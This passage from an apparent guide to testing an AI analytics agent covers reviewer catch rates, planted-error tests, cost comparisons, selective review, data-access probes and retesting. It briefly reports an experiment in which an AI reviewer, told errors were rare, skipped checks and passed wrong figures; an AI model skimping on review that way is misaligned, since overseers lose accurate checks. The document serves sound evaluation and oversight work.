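If an agent makes errors in 10 per cent of analyses and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, four analyses in 100 will contain an undetected error (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04). Halving the agent's error rate would reduce this to two in 100, as would raising the catch rate to 80 per cent. Improving the reviewer's access to data may be cheaper than buying a better agent.

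A catch rate of 60 per cent is plausible. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found that share of 90 mistakes deliberately inserted into scientific papers. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest.

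The formula assumes that someone corrects every error the reviewer catches. In *EduPanel*, experts often seemed to recognise a bad rating without changing their own. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance payments, therefore treats detection and correction as separate steps. In its standard case, each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so together they remove only 64 per cent of the errors the AI can detect. The retailer should record whether the reviewer noticed a problem and whether the final figure was right.

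### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The retailer can measure *c* like this:

1. Two analysts confirm that a set of past analyses is correct.
2. One of them puts a single error into each of half the analyses. She carries it through the table, chart and text, because an agent's wrong total would normally appear in all three.
3. A manager mixes the analyses into the reviewer's ordinary work.
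4. Afterwards, someone counts how many planted errors the reviewer caught for the right reason, and how many correct analyses she sent back.

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors. Her estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 42 to 75 per cent. If 10 per cent of the agent's analyses contain an error, between 2.5 and 5.8 analyses in 100 would be wrong and undetected. This range would be wider if it included the uncertainty about the agent's error rate.

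Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) planted wrong figures in short financial briefs for an AI reviewer to check. The reviewer caught 89 per cent of the errors that used another company's figure from the same brief, which made the number appear twice, and between 44 and 67 per cent of the other kinds. Litvak doesn't know whether the errors planted in psychology papers resemble the mix of errors in real papers.

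The best material for testing a reviewer is probably the agent's own work. Each task the agent got wrong in the accuracy test provides a realistic error with a known answer, and the retailer can give these to a reviewer who hasn't seen them. If there are too few, the retailer can add planted errors and weight the results by how often the agent makes each type of error. Suppose the reviewer catches 30 per cent of wrong definitions and 80 per cent of wrong digits. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55 per cent. But if 70 per cent of the agent's errors are wrong definitions and the rest are wrong digits, the reviewer would catch only 45 per cent of them.

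Even a realistic test has a higher share of errors than daily work. People tend to miss errors more often when they are rare, so a reviewer who finds 60 per cent of the faulty analyses when half are faulty may find a smaller share when only one in 50 is faulty.

Reviewers may also check less if they believe the agent is rarely wrong. Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3 per cent of the briefs contained an error, when 30 per cent did. Of 40 briefs, it checked nothing in 29 and let a wrong figure through in 9 (22.5 per cent). When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used a single AI model whose instructions stated the costs of checking, so people may behave differently. Still, a company that tells its reviewers the agent is "97 per cent accurate" should make sure the figure applies to the work they are checking.

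### The cost of doing the work by hand

An error rate of 5 per cent sounds bad until someone measures the analysts. The retailer should have a few of them do some of the test tasks without AI, timing them and marking their answers by the same standard. It can then compare three ways of working, counting everything in hours of staff time:

- **By hand:** time to do the work + error rate by hand × cost of an undetected error
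- **Agent with review:** time to ask + time to check + *p* × *c* × time to repair + *p* × (1 − *c*) × cost of an undetected error
- **Agent without review:** time to ask + *p* × cost of an undetected error

The error rate by hand is the rate that remains after the analysts' existing checks. The formulas assume that repaired analyses are correct and that the reviewer raises no false alarms.

| | Routine sales query | Sales figure for the board | Monthly forecast | Effect of discounts |
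|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours by hand | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Error rate by hand | 3% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Hours to ask the agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Hours to check | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Agent's error rate (*p*) | 5% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Hours to repair a caught error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Hours lost to an undetected error | 2 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
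| **Total by hand** | 1.1 | 4.0 | 13.0 | **40.0** |
| **Total, agent with review** | 0.4 | **2.4** | **7.0** | 58.1 |
| **Total, agent without review** | **0.2** | 5.1 | 10.3 | 80.5 |

Routine queries are cheapest without review, the board's figure and the forecast are cheapest with review, and the discount analysis is cheapest to do by hand. The agent, error rate and reviewer are the same in the first two columns, and only the cost of a mistake differs.

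The discount result also depends heavily on the reviewer. If she caught 80 per cent of errors instead of 40, the agent with review would take 27.7 hours, less than the analyst. The retailer could try to reach that rate by having her check the three steps from Ashton's contract before she looks at the estimate.

The cost of an undetected error is the hardest number to estimate. Lijo suggests working out the break-even cost instead, by dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. He applies this to an earlier experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by 0.245 extra errors gives a break-even cost of about 47 minutes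 per error. AI was therefore worth using on that problem only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to put right, which is unlikely for advice to a client. Managers can usually judge whether a mistake would exceed such a figure, even if they can't name an exact cost.

### Which results need a review

Experts who review every output from an agent still spend time on every task, but releasing answers without review risks letting through substandard work. Cho and Sun (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. Some managers see little point in buying an agent if a person has to check everything it does, while others consider it reckless to use any unchecked result.

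Full review can still save a lot of time when checking is much quicker than doing the work. Lijo reanalyses OpenAI's GDPval, a test on professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. Reviewing every answer would limit the speed-up over working by hand to about 3.7 times, however good the model. For GPT-5, which is now old, Lijo estimates a speed-up of between 1.1 and 3.6 times, depending on how long it takes to repair a failed answer. The case against full review is stronger for work like the discount analysis, where checking the assumptions can take nearly as long as doing the analysis.

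Skipping review can also be reasonable. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 financial briefs without an error, which suggests an error rate below about 2 per cent for that narrow task. In one part of the experiment, a second model checked 20 drafts line by line and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost more than twice as much as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

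Review is worth its cost when

*p* × *c* × (cost of an undetected error − time to repair) > time to check.

In the retailer's example, this means reviewing a sales query if an undetected error would waste more than about nine hours. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for figures that software reads from financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because the costs of errors and reviews differ.

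The retailer can use the same formula to work out how much evidence it needs before it drops a review. For routine queries, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below about 28 per cent, and ten tasks without an error are enough to show that. For the board's figure, the threshold is 0.42 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below that takes about 700 tasks without an error, so the retailer will probably never have enough evidence to stop reviewing the figure.

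The retailer can review only the doubtful results if it can reliably identify them. When Ahuja told models to cite their sources and state their confidence, reviewers could skip about half of the output, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1 per cent limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the model also check its own work nearly doubled the running time, and errors stayed within the limit in only 16 configurations.

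Cho and Sun developed a stricter method in which one AI model answers questions about company accounts and another scores the answers. Experts mark a sample, and a statistical test then sets a cut-off score above which answers can go out unreviewed, with an error rate of at most 5 per cent. As the experts marked more answers, the share that could skip review rose from 2.5 to 24 per cent, which still left people to handle about three-quarters of the questions. About 1.2 per cent of the answers that skipped review were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5 per cent limit or released almost nothing.

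The retailer has to test any such cut-off on tasks it didn't use to choose it. Lijo gives an example in which an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task. After ten runs of each, about 38 per cent of the tasks will have at least nine successes by luck. A company that labels these tasks "reliable" will measure a 93 per cent success rate on them, but the rate on the next run will be 80 per cent. Adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes also inflates the measured success rate, so the retailer should set aside some tasks for the final test and hide them from whoever writes the instructions.

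### What an accuracy score leaves out

An agent can give the right answer and still break the company's rules. Ahuja lists three requirements that the accuracy tests didn't cover: keeping data within permitted boundaries, behaving the same way after the model changes, and recording who approved each result.

The retailer can test data access by asking questions that the agent shouldn't answer. For example, a tester using a shop manager's account could ask for another shop's payroll, or for the average salary of a department with one employee, which would reveal that person's pay. Even if the agent refuses all 60 of 60 such requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be almost 5 per cent. Having the database deny access is safer than relying on the agent to refuse. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change tables unless its work requires it.

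Confidentiality also depends on how the supplier handles data. Before the test begins, the organisation should find out which data goes to the supplier, how long the supplier keeps it, and whether the supplier can use it for training. Sending real customer records to a supplier for an accuracy test without settling these questions may itself break confidentiality rules.

Finally, another person should be able to reproduce a result. The log should record the original request, the model version and settings, the agent's instructions, the code it ran, and the date or version of the data. The data version matters because a table that staff update every night may give a different total a week later, even if the analysis was correct. The retailer can test the log by choosing ten results at random and asking an analyst who wasn't involved to recreate them without the agent. If she can't, the retailer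 will have trouble explaining a disputed figure to an auditor.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system that was tested. Cho and Sun's guarantee, for example, assumes that the models and the rules for running them stay the same. The retailer should decide in advance how much of the test to repeat after each kind of change, since not every change requires repeating all of it.

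| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or reasoning setting | The whole accuracy test, and the reviewer's test if the agent makes new kinds of error |
| New instructions or tools | The whole accuracy test, including tasks where the agent should stop |
| A new table, column or definition | The tasks that use it, after correcting the known answers |
| A new kind of request | A new set of tasks for that work |
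| New reviewers or a heavier workload | The planted-error test |

The old and new versions should do the same tasks, so that the retailer can count what got better and what got worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares a model with itself, which shows how much difference chance alone produces. Suppose two runs of the old version disagree on 12 of 300 tasks, six in each direction. The new version then gets nine tasks right that the old one got wrong, and 21 wrong that the old one got right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 per cent of the time, so the retailer should look at the 21 tasks before it accepts the upgrade. If they all involve returned goods, the retailer may be able to fix the problem or keep those queries with an analyst.

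Suppliers sometimes update a model without telling customers. The retailer can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and it can rerun 20 known queries every week to check whether performance has dropped. A test this small will miss a gradual decline, but it should reveal a sudden one, such as an agent that has started counting cancelled orders as sales.

The test tasks also become less useful with age. Staff learn which ones the agent fails and adjust its instructions to fix those failures, while the business adds shops and products that the old tasks don't cover. At each full retest, an organisation can replace perhaps a quarter of the tasks with recent requests whose answers two analysts have confirmed. This keeps the test close to current work and leaves enough old tasks for comparison.
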